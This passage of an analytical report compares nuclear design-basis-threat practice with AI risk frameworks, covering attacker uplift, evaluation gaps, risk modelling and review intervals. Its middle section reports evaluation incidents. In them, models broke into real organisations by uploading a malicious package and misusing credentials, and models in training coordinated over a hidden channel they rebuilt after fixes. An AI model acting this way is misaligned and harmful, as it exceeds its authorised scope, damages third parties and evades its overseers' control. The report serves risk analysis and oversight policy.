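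These cases show that some people with few resources can now carry out attacks on many victims, which is enough to rule out a list of adversaries made up only of states and large gangs. They don't measure uplift the way a trial does, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones, sees only people who use its own models, and can't know what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. The attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are weaker than its most capable classes, Fable and Mythos.

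### Attackers of nuclear sites

The six people who want the plutonium can also use AI. Lackner and Kara examined how much it might help such attackers, drawing on the 2025 talks between nuclear security experts and AI developers (two online meetings and separate consultations). They divided an attack into three phases: choosing a target, planning the attack and acquiring the skills for it, and carrying it out.

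The participating experts generally agreed that AI would help mainly with the first two. A good deal of information about civilian nuclear sites is public, in licence applications, environmental reviews and court records, but it has been too extensive and too technical for most attackers to use. A model could go through it quickly and help even a less capable group find a weak site. At the highest-risk sites, somebody would probably still have to get in physically, so the experts expected better-chosen and better-planned attacks more than new kinds of attack. They also thought AI might help attackers hack a site's alarms or write messages to recruit an insider.

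Some of the experts doubted that the newest models add much, because older software can also sort through large amounts of data. The study collected expert opinion and ran no experiment, so it can't show whether they are right. It also explicitly excluded attacks on AI systems that nuclear sites use.

If the experts are right, AI changes only some of the entries in a DBT. It might improve the attackers' planning and computer skills, and perhaps their chances of finding an insider, but it doesn't give them more people or explosives. In the model DBT for the invented plutonium store, the armed attackers know the layout and can stage a diversion, so the description already includes much of what they could learn from AI. A site whose DBT describes poorly informed attackers has more to change.

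The method still works in this case because the attackers' new skill does not come from the plutonium. Officials can revise the entry for planning skills, and the operator can recalculate how long the attack would take and how soon the guards would notice it.

Lackner and Kara conclude that both communities share responsibility but that most of the work will fall to the nuclear side. Developers can't anticipate every weakness at every site, partly because so much about the sites is secret, and they can't enforce safeguards on open-weight models. This conclusion is convenient for the developers in the Frontier Model Forum, which paid for the workshops. Still, an operator would take a considerable risk by relying on every developer in the world to refuse dangerous requests.

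### When there is no hostile user

Every attacker described so far in this section is a person who means harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, disclosed cases with no such person, in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and published an alignment assessment, a study of whether the models had behaved as their developer intended.

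In each test, the model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. The models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a real security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

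Officials who followed the IAEA's procedure would have struggled to include such an attacker in a DBT, because nobody had a motive to harm the victims. The testers were doing legitimate work, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had any aim beyond the task. The company attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

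These models' behaviour also depends heavily on their circumstances. When Anthropic reran parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Similar changes made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when it had unambiguous evidence that it was on the real internet. A third model, which Anthropic uses for internal research, abandoned its attack once it realised that its surroundings were real, but carried on in most reruns. A DBT can specify that an attacker is willing to kill, but it is much harder to specify the willingness of a model that may stop or continue depending on a few lines of text.

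The number of attackers may not be fixed either. Each Anthropic incident involved a single copy of a model. In OpenAI's case, according to a timeline that CSIS cites, several models in training had coordinated through shared infrastructure weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had recreated their communication channel, and they later used it in the attack.

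Such behaviour can also occur when a model's internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident at AISI, whose testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 access. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried attacks* quotes AISI as saying it could not yet be certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. According to the AI Incident Database, AISI contained the activity and nobody has identified any resulting harm.

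Even a model's developer can find it difficult to establish what the model believed. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly wrote that they were in a simulation. In September it decided it had relied too much on what they wrote. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fictional, clearer instructions may be enough to prevent further attacks. If it would attack anyway, the testers need to make sure it can't reach anything real.

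Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, and it found no attempt to hide what the models had done. Newer models aren't consistently better or worse. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for the later Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Neither result translates directly into a real-world rate. In Anthropic's simulation, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did something harmful only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

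## Harms that cannot be listed in advance

The design basis threat (DBT) for the plutonium store covers two acts, theft and sabotage. Criminals might also steal the staff's cars or send fraudulent emails from the institute's computers, but the DBT can leave out both crimes because neither would release radiation or put plutonium in anyone's hands. To do serious harm with plutonium, somebody has to take it away or scatter it where it is, so officials can be fairly sure that covering theft and sabotage is enough.

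The developer of a general-purpose AI model can't be sure that a list of the model's possible harms is complete. The model can write software, explain chemistry and talk for hours with a lonely person, and the harm each ability might do depends on who uses it and for what. Assessors still need a list, because it is hard to write a test for a harm that nobody has thought of.

### Where the lists come from

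The European Union's Code of Practice starts with four risks that every developer who signs it must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, for example through deception or personalised persuasion.

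The European Commission also requires developers to look for risks beyond these four. Its examples include major accidents, damage to public mental health, the concentration of power and harm to animals. To count, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely. These conditions exclude harms that an older model could cause just as well, such as fake product reviews, and harms that fall entirely outside Europe. They also leave a lot to the developer's judgment, so two companies with similar models could list different risks.

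Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) has a shorter list, with two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned models with extensive access to sensitive assets, and one for models that automate or dramatically accelerate research. It has none for cyberattacks, manipulation, or nuclear and radiological weapons, although the version that METR compared in 2025 covered all CBRN weapons. Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability, but no score on those tests would by itself cross a threshold in this policy. The company says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns in its usage policy and in separate documents for regulators.

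OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with European and Californian law, uses the same four categories as the Code but treats them unevenly. It has no capability tiers for manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. It also says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its definition of severe harm refers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, which fits a cyberattack on a power grid better than a million small frauds.

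| Harm | EU Code | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Must assess | Two thresholds | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Must assess | No threshold | Listed, with threat models still in development |
| Cyberattacks | Must assess | No threshold | Three tiers |
| Loss of control | Must assess | Threshold for misaligned models | Three tiers, mostly exploratory |
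| Automated AI research | Part of loss of control | Threshold | Part of loss of control |
| Manipulation | Must assess | No threshold | Listed, without tiers |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a second policy with a different list, tracks three areas of capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives the criteria for including an area. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Most of these are sensible ways to set priorities, but requiring a danger to be measurable excludes harms that nobody knows how to measure, even if they are severe.

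Persuasion shows how much such choices can matter, because its place in risk frameworks changed even though models presumably became no less persuasive. When OpenAI adopted these criteria in April 2025, it stopped specifically evaluating its models' ability to persuade, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), even though recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that area. Later that year, the EU Code made manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, and OpenAI's newer framework includes it again.

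### 960 combinations

A harm on a list isn't yet something an assessor can test. The assessor also has to decide who is trying to cause it, how they go about it and what kind of access to the model they have. Suppose there are five types of actor: a novice, a trained scientist, a criminal gang, a well-funded terrorist group and a state. Suppose there are eight harms, made up of the four CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, fraud and drone attacks, and that each has six pathways. For a cyberattack, these might be a known software flaw, an undiscovered one, a stolen password, a deceived employee, a bribed employee and a compromised supplier. Finally, suppose there are four kinds of access: the public service, the public service after somebody has got round its safeguards, a vetted customer's less restricted account, and a downloaded copy. The number of combinations is

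5 × 8 × 6 × 4 = 960

The European Commission considers at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations. At 20 days each, one team would need 19,200 working days, or about 77 years, to evaluate all 960 combinations. A laboratory that wants to release its model next month might evaluate a dozen of them with several teams.

Assessors can shorten the list to 240 combinations by testing a model with its safeguards removed, because the result usually sets an upper limit for all four kinds of access. Experts can drop other combinations that make little sense, such as a lone novice building a nuclear weapon. But assessors can't safely merge the actors, because a model that doesn't help an expert may still help a novice. Each new harm also adds another 120 combinations.

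The operator of a plutonium store also has many possible attacks to consider, but the site limits the routes attackers can take. Nothing similar limits how people might use a model.

If 50 of the 960 combinations were dangerous, a random sample of 12 would miss all of them more than half the time. Assessors usually test the combinations that worry them most, which works much better than random sampling if those include the dangerous ones.

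### What a clean result means

In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then sets thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. It treats a model that reaches none of these thresholds as posing an acceptable risk, reasoning that it shouldn't have the abilities that the severe scenarios require. Google says it continues to look for other areas of risk, but a harm that nobody has foreseen can't affect that judgment.

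The full inference from a test to that decision has three steps:

low score → the model lacks the tested ability → the model can't contribute to the listed harm → the model can't contribute to any severe harm

An assessor who was 90 per cent confident in each of three steps, given the ones before it, would be about 73 per cent confident in the conclusion (0.9³).

A low score doesn't show that a model lacks an ability if the testers haven't drawn out what the model can do. Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations in 2024 lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, although it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A model that succeeds at a task 5 per cent of the time has about a 92 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. An attacker who can recognise a successful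 attempt, as a hacker usually can, would therefore find the model far more useful than a single attempt suggests.

OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. Google acknowledges that other people may try much harder than its own testers to draw out a capability, except in AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than Google itself. The EU Code requires testers to match the techniques of people who might misuse the model, so they have to guess how patient and inventive those people will be. They must also reduce the chance that a model recognises a test and deliberately does badly.

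A test that draws out everything a model can do may still measure the wrong thing. OpenAI describes its routine evaluations as proxies, and says that a low score can help to rule out a dangerous capability but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. A low score is informative if the test is easier than the real task and requires the same skills. For example, a model that can't answer written questions about a laboratory procedure probably can't guide a novice through it. But its failure wouldn't show whether it could help an attacker buy the finished product from a careless supplier instead. High scores can also mislead. Models that had outperformed virologists on written questions gave novices little measurable help in a laboratory.

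Assessors sometimes choose a proxy because the alternatives are too difficult. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI, but Anthropic tests only AI research for now. It says that models are probably strongest in AI research and that the other fields are harder to assess. Both reasons are reasonable, but a low score in AI research would be only indirect evidence about weapons development.

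Improving existing tests doesn't help with harms that nobody thought to test for. Before July 2026, OpenAI's risk categories included cyberattacks and loss of control, but the attack on Hugging Face started inside a test of hacking ability, so the assessment itself was the source of the danger. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concluded that the company needed a broader approach than its existing framework. The following month, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour it had observed in the previous six months.

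The three gaps need different remedies. More attempts and better prompting help reveal hidden abilities, and realistic trials improve on weak proxies. Finding a harm that nobody has listed requires exploring without a specific target, so the EU Code requires some open-ended testing. It also requires monitoring after release. A developer that spends its whole budget repeating the same biology questions will get a more precise answer about biology but learn nothing about the other gaps.

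Clear test results are also becoming harder to get. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. To avoid relying on that judgment alone, it published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by the model. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. That is a good way to handle inconclusive tests, but it helps only with harms already on the list.

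### The same skill in a defender's hands

If plutonium leaves the vault without permission, something has gone wrong, whoever took it. But when a model finds a serious flaw in a web browser, nobody can tell from that alone whether anything has gone wrong, because an attacker can use the flaw to break into computers and the browser's maker can repair it. Finding the flaw takes much the same skill in both cases.

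People in the field call such abilities dual-use. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It wrote that such advances can strengthen defences but can also make attacks faster and larger. Biology is similar, since a model that can help design a vaccine has to know a good deal about the virus.

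A design basis threat (DBT) lists acts such as theft, which is a breach of security in itself. An AI safety framework mostly lists model abilities. A model that crosses a capability threshold has not breached anything and may be doing exactly what its developer built it to do. Crossing the threshold means only that the developer now has to consider who can use the ability and what they could do with it.

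The same ambiguity affects safeguards. Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to look for flaws in a piece of software, and ten of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 95 per cent of the attackers and 5 per cent of everyone else would stop nine or ten attackers and about 500 legitimate users. Some developers therefore exempt users they have checked. Anthropic, for example, allows trusted users exemptions from its filters against chemical and biological misuse. An exemption is useful to a vaccine laboratory, but whether the exemption is safe depends on how well the developer checked the laboratory.

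Whether an ability does more good than harm also depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Google recommends only moderately strong protection for the weights of a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because defenders could respond with automated tools. It is less hopeful about CBRN weapons, since defences against some of them are hard to build. It still recommends the same level of protection there, because the people who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't steal it. An assessor who measured only the model's abilities would miss both how well defenders could respond and who could steal the model.

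### Multiplying the steps of an attack

Some researchers want to estimate how much harm a model is likely to cause, instead of only checking whether it reaches a threshold. The EU Code allows such estimates, for example as a range of probabilities combined with a range of damage in euros.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the procedure from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) to hacking. The modellers choose attack scenarios and divide each into four factors: the number of attackers, how often they attack, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the damage if it does. They estimate the probability of success from the stages of the attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods.

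The first step is to estimate these factors for attackers who use little or no AI, based on threat intelligence and past cases. The next is to choose indicators that assessors can measure, such as a model's score on a hacking benchmark, and estimate how each factor would change at a given score. Nine cybersecurity experts gave such estimates in a Delphi study, in which participants answer over several rounds and can revise their estimates after seeing the group's answers. Language models also produced estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. Finally, a computer repeatedly draws a value for every factor from the range of estimates and combines these values to produce a probability distribution for the total risk in each scenario.

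An invented example of extortion by criminal gangs shows how the multiplication works:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 200 | 300 |
| Attacks per gang each year | 5 | 10 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Chance of then spreading undetected | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of then causing a loss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss per successful attack | $1 million | $1 million |
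| Expected annual loss | $30 million | $180 million |

The expected loss rises sixfold, though no single factor more than doubles. A test of how much AI helps gangs get into networks would have found an improvement of only a third. The model also includes the number of attackers and how often they try, which capability tests leave out. Anyone who disagrees with a figure can replace it and see how the expected loss changes.

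Errors in the factors multiply too. Suppose each of the six factors could be three times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the total is uncertain by a factor of roughly 3^√6, or about 15. The $180 million estimate could then be anything from $12 million to $2.7 billion. If the experts all overestimate AI, or all underestimate it, the error could be much larger.

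The calculation does not close the earlier gaps either. The modellers still choose the scenarios, so a harm they haven't thought of adds nothing to the total. If the indicator is a benchmark score, the estimate is only as good as the benchmark and the effort that testers put into it. The experts must also judge how much a score of, say, 60 per cent should matter, which is difficult even for someone who knows hacking well.

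Nuclear security specialists have considered a similar approach. Congress directed the agency that secures American nuclear weapons to ask the National Academies whether it should use probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chance of a disaster by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. In *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (National Research Council, 2011), the Academies' committee advised against using the method "at this time" to design security for the weapons sites.

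According to the National Research Council, there was no comprehensive analytical basis for working out which strategies a "malicious, creative, and deliberate adversary" might use, or how likely each was to succeed. Engineers can estimate how often a pump and its backup will fail together because those failures aren't deliberate. Attackers, however, look for the worst moment to strike, and they change their plans when the defences change.

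Suppose 90 per cent of attacks on a riverside site come through the main gate and 10 per cent come by river. Attacks succeed 30 per cent of the time at the gate and 10 per cent of the time by river, so 28 per cent succeed overall. The operator then strengthens the gate, cutting the success rate there to 5 per cent. An analyst who assumes that attackers will keep using the two routes in the same proportions predicts an overall success rate of 5.5 per cent. If they all switch to the river, the actual rate is 10 per cent, nearly twice as high. An analyst can underestimate risk in the same way after a developer blocks one way round a model's safeguards, because attackers may switch to another.

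The committee still thought some risk assessment techniques could help the agency understand its weaknesses and decide where to spend money. It found three main shortcomings, one of which was the set of attack scenarios in use at the time. It recommended more creative ways of inventing scenarios, a wider range of adversary objectives and tactics, and regular checks of what an attacker could find out about a site. Even a method with only two acts to prevent can therefore fail to anticipate how someone might commit them. Critics of the American rule for reactors make a similar point about its omission of air attacks.

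The committee's objection applies more strongly to some AI risks than to others. Criminals hack companies every day, so modellers can compare their predictions with the following year's losses. Attackers will still adapt, but modellers will see when their predictions were wrong. There have been very few attempts to cause mass deaths with a biological weapon, so estimates of that risk depend almost entirely on expert judgment and nobody can check them in the same way. A quantitative model of biological attacks may still help show which step matters most, but it would be unwise to approve an AI system's release because the final figure was just below some limit.

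### When a short list is enough

A developer might reply that it doesn't need a complete list, because a few harms, such as an engineered pandemic, could be bad enough to justify strong precautions by themselves. Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its thresholds specifically to identify the critical threats that call for the strictest treatment. A company that tried to assess all 960 combinations equally would probably assess most of them badly.

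Developers cannot list every harm in advance, which is a good argument for precautions that work against many harms at once. If a model's biological abilities justify protecting its weights from theft, the same protection keeps thieves from using the model for fraud, even if nobody listed fraud. Account checks and the ability to withdraw a model have similarly broad effects. The developer introduces these precautions once any one listed harm crosses its threshold.

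The argument is weaker for precautions aimed at a particular subject, because a developer needs to list a harm before it can build that kind of safeguard against it. A filter for questions about pathogens won't detect a request to break into a hospital's computers, and Anthropic's filters for biological misuse may work very well without preventing manipulation.

The case for relying on a list of harms is even weaker when a model crosses no threshold. The developer is then using the list to decide that it needs no extra precautions, rather than to decide which precautions to strengthen. That decision is justified only if the list covers every serious harm, or if some listed ability rises early enough to give warning of the unlisted ones. The second condition may often hold, since models tend to improve at many things together, but the developer can't count on it for a model with unusual training.

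A company that runs a general-purpose model on its own servers can watch for unexpected misuse and add safeguards later. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't do this, so any harm it failed to list in advance is much harder to correct.

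## How fast the threat changes and when to revise

The IAEA gives 12 to 18 months as an example of how often states might review their threat assessment and the design basis threats (DBTs) based on it. Officials repeat the process they used for the original assessment. If that assessment still holds, they can leave it and the DBTs unchanged.

An interval that long is safe only if attackers rarely become much more dangerous within it. That is usually true of attackers with drills and rifles, but it seems much less likely to be true of AI models.

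### Reviews between the scheduled ones

Some events should prompt officials to review the DBT early. The IAEA lists any act, at home or abroad, that significantly changes the threat or how people perceive it, even if the act involves nothing nuclear. If thieves used drones to drop explosives on a bank's cash depot, officials could reasonably ask whether the same thieves might attack a plutonium store. Other grounds for an early review include a change in who is legally responsible for responding to an attack, a change at the sites themselves, and a request from an operator or a technical adviser.

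A full review takes time, and an attacker may arrive with a new weapon before the review is finished. The IAEA therefore wants authorities and operators to have a quick way to share threat information. It also suggests that states define elevated threat levels in advance, each with extra measures that operators must take when the state declares it. At the invented plutonium store, the first level might mean searching every vehicle, and the second might mean stopping all movements of plutonium and bringing in armed police. The institute could then train for both levels, and nobody would have to negotiate the measures during an emergency.

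### How long revision took after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC reviewed its security requirements and decided that parts of its DBTs were too weak. It consulted government agencies and the industry and studied intelligence on what attackers could do. On 29 April 2003, nineteen months after the attacks, it ordered reactors and the most sensitive fuel plants to prepare for a stronger threat. Operators had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles further from the buildings, and screen staff more thoroughly.

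Putting the new threat into regulations took four more years. A citizens' group petitioned for tougher DBTs in July 2004, and in August 2005 Congress told the NRC to revise them and gave it twelve factors to consider. The agency published a proposal that November and received 919 comments. The final rule took effect on 18 April 2007.

The second delay did less harm than the first because the orders already bound the operators, and the NRC used what it learned from enforcing them to write the rule. Since 1979, the NRC has also periodically reviewed the threat with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, and it can update the restricted details of the DBT without another rulemaking. The American system can therefore change requirements faster by order than by rulemaking, though even the orders took more than a year and a half.

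Revision is slow partly because an incident doesn't determine what the next DBT should be. Nineteen hijackers took part in the September 11 attacks, and some commenters wanted reactors to prepare for at least that many attackers. The NRC replied that one official report described four separate hijackings, while the FBI counted a single act by four coordinated teams. The same event is therefore evidence for an attacking force of about five or of nineteen, depending on how it is counted. The NRC treated this disagreement as one part of a larger statistical analysis.

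The Department of Energy, which has its own DBT for the sites holding American nuclear weapons material, was no quicker to revise it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2004 that the department had taken almost two years to replace its 1999 DBT. GAO blamed a late intelligence assessment, a long internal review, and sharp arguments about the size of the threat and the money available to meet it. The new version, from May 2003, assumed a smaller threat in most cases than the intelligence agencies had described. The department raised the assumed threat again in October 2004 and gave its sites until 2008 to comply.

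Regulators also need to know whether sites can meet the current DBT. *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that after 2001 the NRC increased its mock-attack inspections from once every eight years to once every three. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to stop the mock attackers, but that in recent years about 5 to 10 per cent have failed annually. Lyman has long criticized the agency, which makes this acknowledgement of improvement more persuasive.

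### The revision under way in 2026

A review can also lower the requirements. In October 2025 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, sent the NRC a non-public letter recommending changes to the DBT. Agency staff then met with the association and several power companies to clarify the letter, according to *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026).

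NRC (2026) announced another closed meeting in June with stakeholders who had security clearances, and NRC's *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat* (2026) lists one more in July. Both concerned the DBT for sabotage in light of a 2025 executive order that directs the agency to reduce unnecessary burdens and respond to "credible risks". In August the commissioners voted 5 to 0 to hold their own closed meeting on the 26th. NRC's *Full Written Explanation* (2026) gives the subject as "Proposed Changes to the Design Basis Threat" but does not describe the changes.

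The rule that the NRC proposed in June would change how often operators have to check themselves against the attackers described in its published DBT, but not the description itself. Power reactors currently review their security programmes every 24 months. Under the proposal, the timing would depend on risk. Security staff would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of every year, although each site would still hold at least one a year. Some stores of spent fuel could stop preparing for the DBT.

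The NRC argues that mature programmes no longer need so many fixed requirements. When it announced the proposal, its chairman, Ho K. Nieh, said its rules had reflected "the threats and technologies of the past". UCS's *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) quotes Lyman, a UCS employee, as saying that the aim is simply to save owners money. In the September article, Lyman adds that drones and AI-assisted cyberattacks are making the threat worse just as the NRC relaxes its requirements.

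Reviewing at fixed intervals can waste money at a site where nothing has changed, but it makes the operator look even when it expects to find nothing. A review triggered by a change in risk depends on someone noticing the change, and the people best placed to notice are often the ones who would have to pay for the response.

### How much AI ability grows between reviews

If an ability doubles every D months and assessors review it every T months, it grows between reviews by a factor of

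2^(T/D)

Researchers often measure AI ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) estimated that this length was doubling roughly every eight months for cybersecurity tasks. METR found a doubling time of about seven months for a mix of mostly software tasks between 2019 and early 2025, and closer to four months when it counted only the newest models. These estimates are old by the standards of the field, so it is worth trying several values of the doubling time, D.

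| Doubling time | Review every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 4.8 times |

If the length of tasks that models can manage doubles every six months, it would grow from one hour to eight between reviews held at the longer of the IAEA's intervals. Even at the slowest rate in the table, it would grow nearly fivefold. An ability that doubled every eight months would have grown more than 300 times over the 67 months between the September 11 attacks and the NRC's final rule.

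Nothing in a DBT grows this fast. Attackers do acquire new tools, and small drones have changed what a few people can do, but a state that has prepared for six attackers doesn't expect to face 48 eighteen months later.

### Growth in a score and growth in risk

An eightfold increase in task length doesn't make a model eight times as dangerous. Suppose that a model's chance of completing a task is

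p = 1 / (1 + t/h)

where t is the length of the task and h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. The curve is invented, but it has roughly the right shape. Now let h rise from one hour to eight. For a task of six minutes, the chance of success rises from 91 to 99 per cent, which an attacker would barely notice. For an eight-hour task it rises from 11 to 50 per cent. For a task of 1,000 hours it rises about eightfold, but only from 0.1 to 0.8 per cent.

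The effect on risk depends on which tasks an attacker must complete to cause harm. If the attacker lacks a laboratory skill or a supply of uranium, an AI's ability to complete longer software tasks may make no difference. Defenders also affect the risk, for example by delivering software fixes faster.

Risk can also grow faster than the score, because gains at each step of an attack multiply. If the chance of completing each of ten independent steps rises from 50 to 90 per cent, the average score per step increases by 80 per cent, but the chance of completing all ten rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3.

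A doubling time is therefore a poor forecast of harm. It is more useful for deciding when a test result is too old to rely on, because a model several times more capable than the one tested may overcome an obstacle that stopped the earlier model.

### Leaving a margin

States can leave a margin in a DBT for the threat to grow, and developers can do something similar by setting the level that triggers precautions below the level they fear. The growth formula gives a rough idea of how large that margin should be.

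Let L be the ability at which stronger safeguards must be in place, and B the time it takes to build them. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger at one review, nobody looks again for T months, and the safeguards take B months after that. The trigger then has to be no higher than

L / 2^((T + B)/D)

Suppose a developer wants stronger safeguards in place before its models can complete 40-hour hacking tasks. The length of the tasks its models can complete doubles every six months, and the safeguards take six months to build, which is also how long the SL5 Task Force thinks a well-prepared company should need to switch to its highest security level. The developer has to start building when its models can complete tasks of about 14 hours if it holds reviews every three months, or two and a half hours if it holds them every eighteen months.

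A margin that large is hard to defend inside a company. It would mean spending heavily on precautions against a model one sixteenth as capable as the one people worry about, and anyone who expected progress to slow soon could reasonably argue for waiting. Frequent reviews reduce the margin needed, which makes it easier to keep, but they don't reduce B. If the safeguards take a year to build, even weekly reviews leave a fourfold gap.

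### Models that improve after release

People can learn to get more out of a model without changing its weights. Somebody may write a program that lets the model run its own code, read the error messages and try again, or that has several copies check one another's work. A better prompt can spread to thousands of users in a day. Cheaper computing has a similar effect, because it lets an attacker afford more attempts.

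An assessment can therefore go out of date even if the developer does not change the model. A nuclear vault's walls also offer less protection as people learn more about drilling, but this happens slowly, and the operator can reinforce them.

A developer that runs the model on its own servers can do the equivalent by tightening the filters or withdrawing the model. Nobody can recall published weights, so a review that finds a new danger in them can help only in other ways, such as by warning software makers or informing the decision about the next release. The developer can add a margin to the model itself only before publication, and that margin has to cover improvements in tools for as long as people use the weights, which may be years. Tools alone probably improve a model more slowly than a new generation of models would, so the doubling times above overstate the margin needed.

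### What should start a review

If a dangerous ability appears at a random moment between two scheduled reviews, the average delay before anyone looks for it is half the interval between reviews, or nine months if reviews happen every eighteen months. Open-weight models have recently trailed closed ones in hacking by six or seven months, so by the time of the review, an open-weight model with the same ability might well be available to download.

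Most developers assess a model before each release, when its abilities have usually changed the most and the developer can still withhold it. This misses threats that emerge earlier or later. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, when there was no release to prompt a review, and tools improve after release.

A review triggered by a jump in capability deals with part of this, since it can apply to a model still in training. The jump is better measured from the last model that had a full assessment than from the previous model. If a developer reviews only when a model is at least twice as capable as the one before, five successive models could each improve by half and together become 7.6 times as capable without triggering a review. The developer also needs a measure of capability that it can run often and with little compute, and such a measure may miss a sudden improvement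 in one dangerous skill.

Incidents are the most convincing trigger for revising a threat model, because they can reveal dangers that nobody thought to test for. But a developer that relied on them alone would revise its threat model only after people had been harmed, as the NRC did after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

The scheduled review is still worth keeping as a backstop to all of these triggers, because it is the only one that doesn't depend on somebody noticing something. For AI, it probably has to happen every few months.

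### What developers have committed to

Developers already combine several of these. Anthropic's 2025 policy called for a full assessment when a model was notably more capable than the last model to be fully assessed. It defined this as either a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better training methods as well as more hardware, or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. The February 2026 version provides for a risk report on Anthropic's models every three to six months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for an evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

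OpenAI's Preparedness Framework relies more on events. It applies to new frontier models and to significant changes in how people can use an existing one, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it.

The EU Code of Practice requires developers to reassess their framework at least once a year and, generally, to update their report on each of their most capable models at least every six months. They must update the report sooner if something seriously undermines the argument that the model's risks are acceptable. The Code's examples include new tools, further training, and an incident or near miss involving a similar model.

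A six-month cycle is two or three times as fast as the IAEA's suggestion. According to the table, ability would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 2.8 between updates, which a moderate margin could cover. Most of these schedules lack a counterpart to the IAEA's elevated threat levels. A capability threshold sets out in advance what a developer will do if its own model improves, but usually not what it will do within a day of learning that criminals have found a way around its filters. For example, when OpenAI found that its models in training were coordinating with one another, a rule agreed beforehand might have kept training stopped until someone had shown that the models' communication channel was closed.

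### Treating a weakened claim as an incident

The Code's idea of updating when an argument fails is similar to a more radical proposal in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025). It would have American developers write a "national security case" before they release a frontier model to the public. This is an argument that the model doesn't pose unacceptable risks to national security, broken down into specific claims with evidence for each. An incident is any event that weakens one of these claims.

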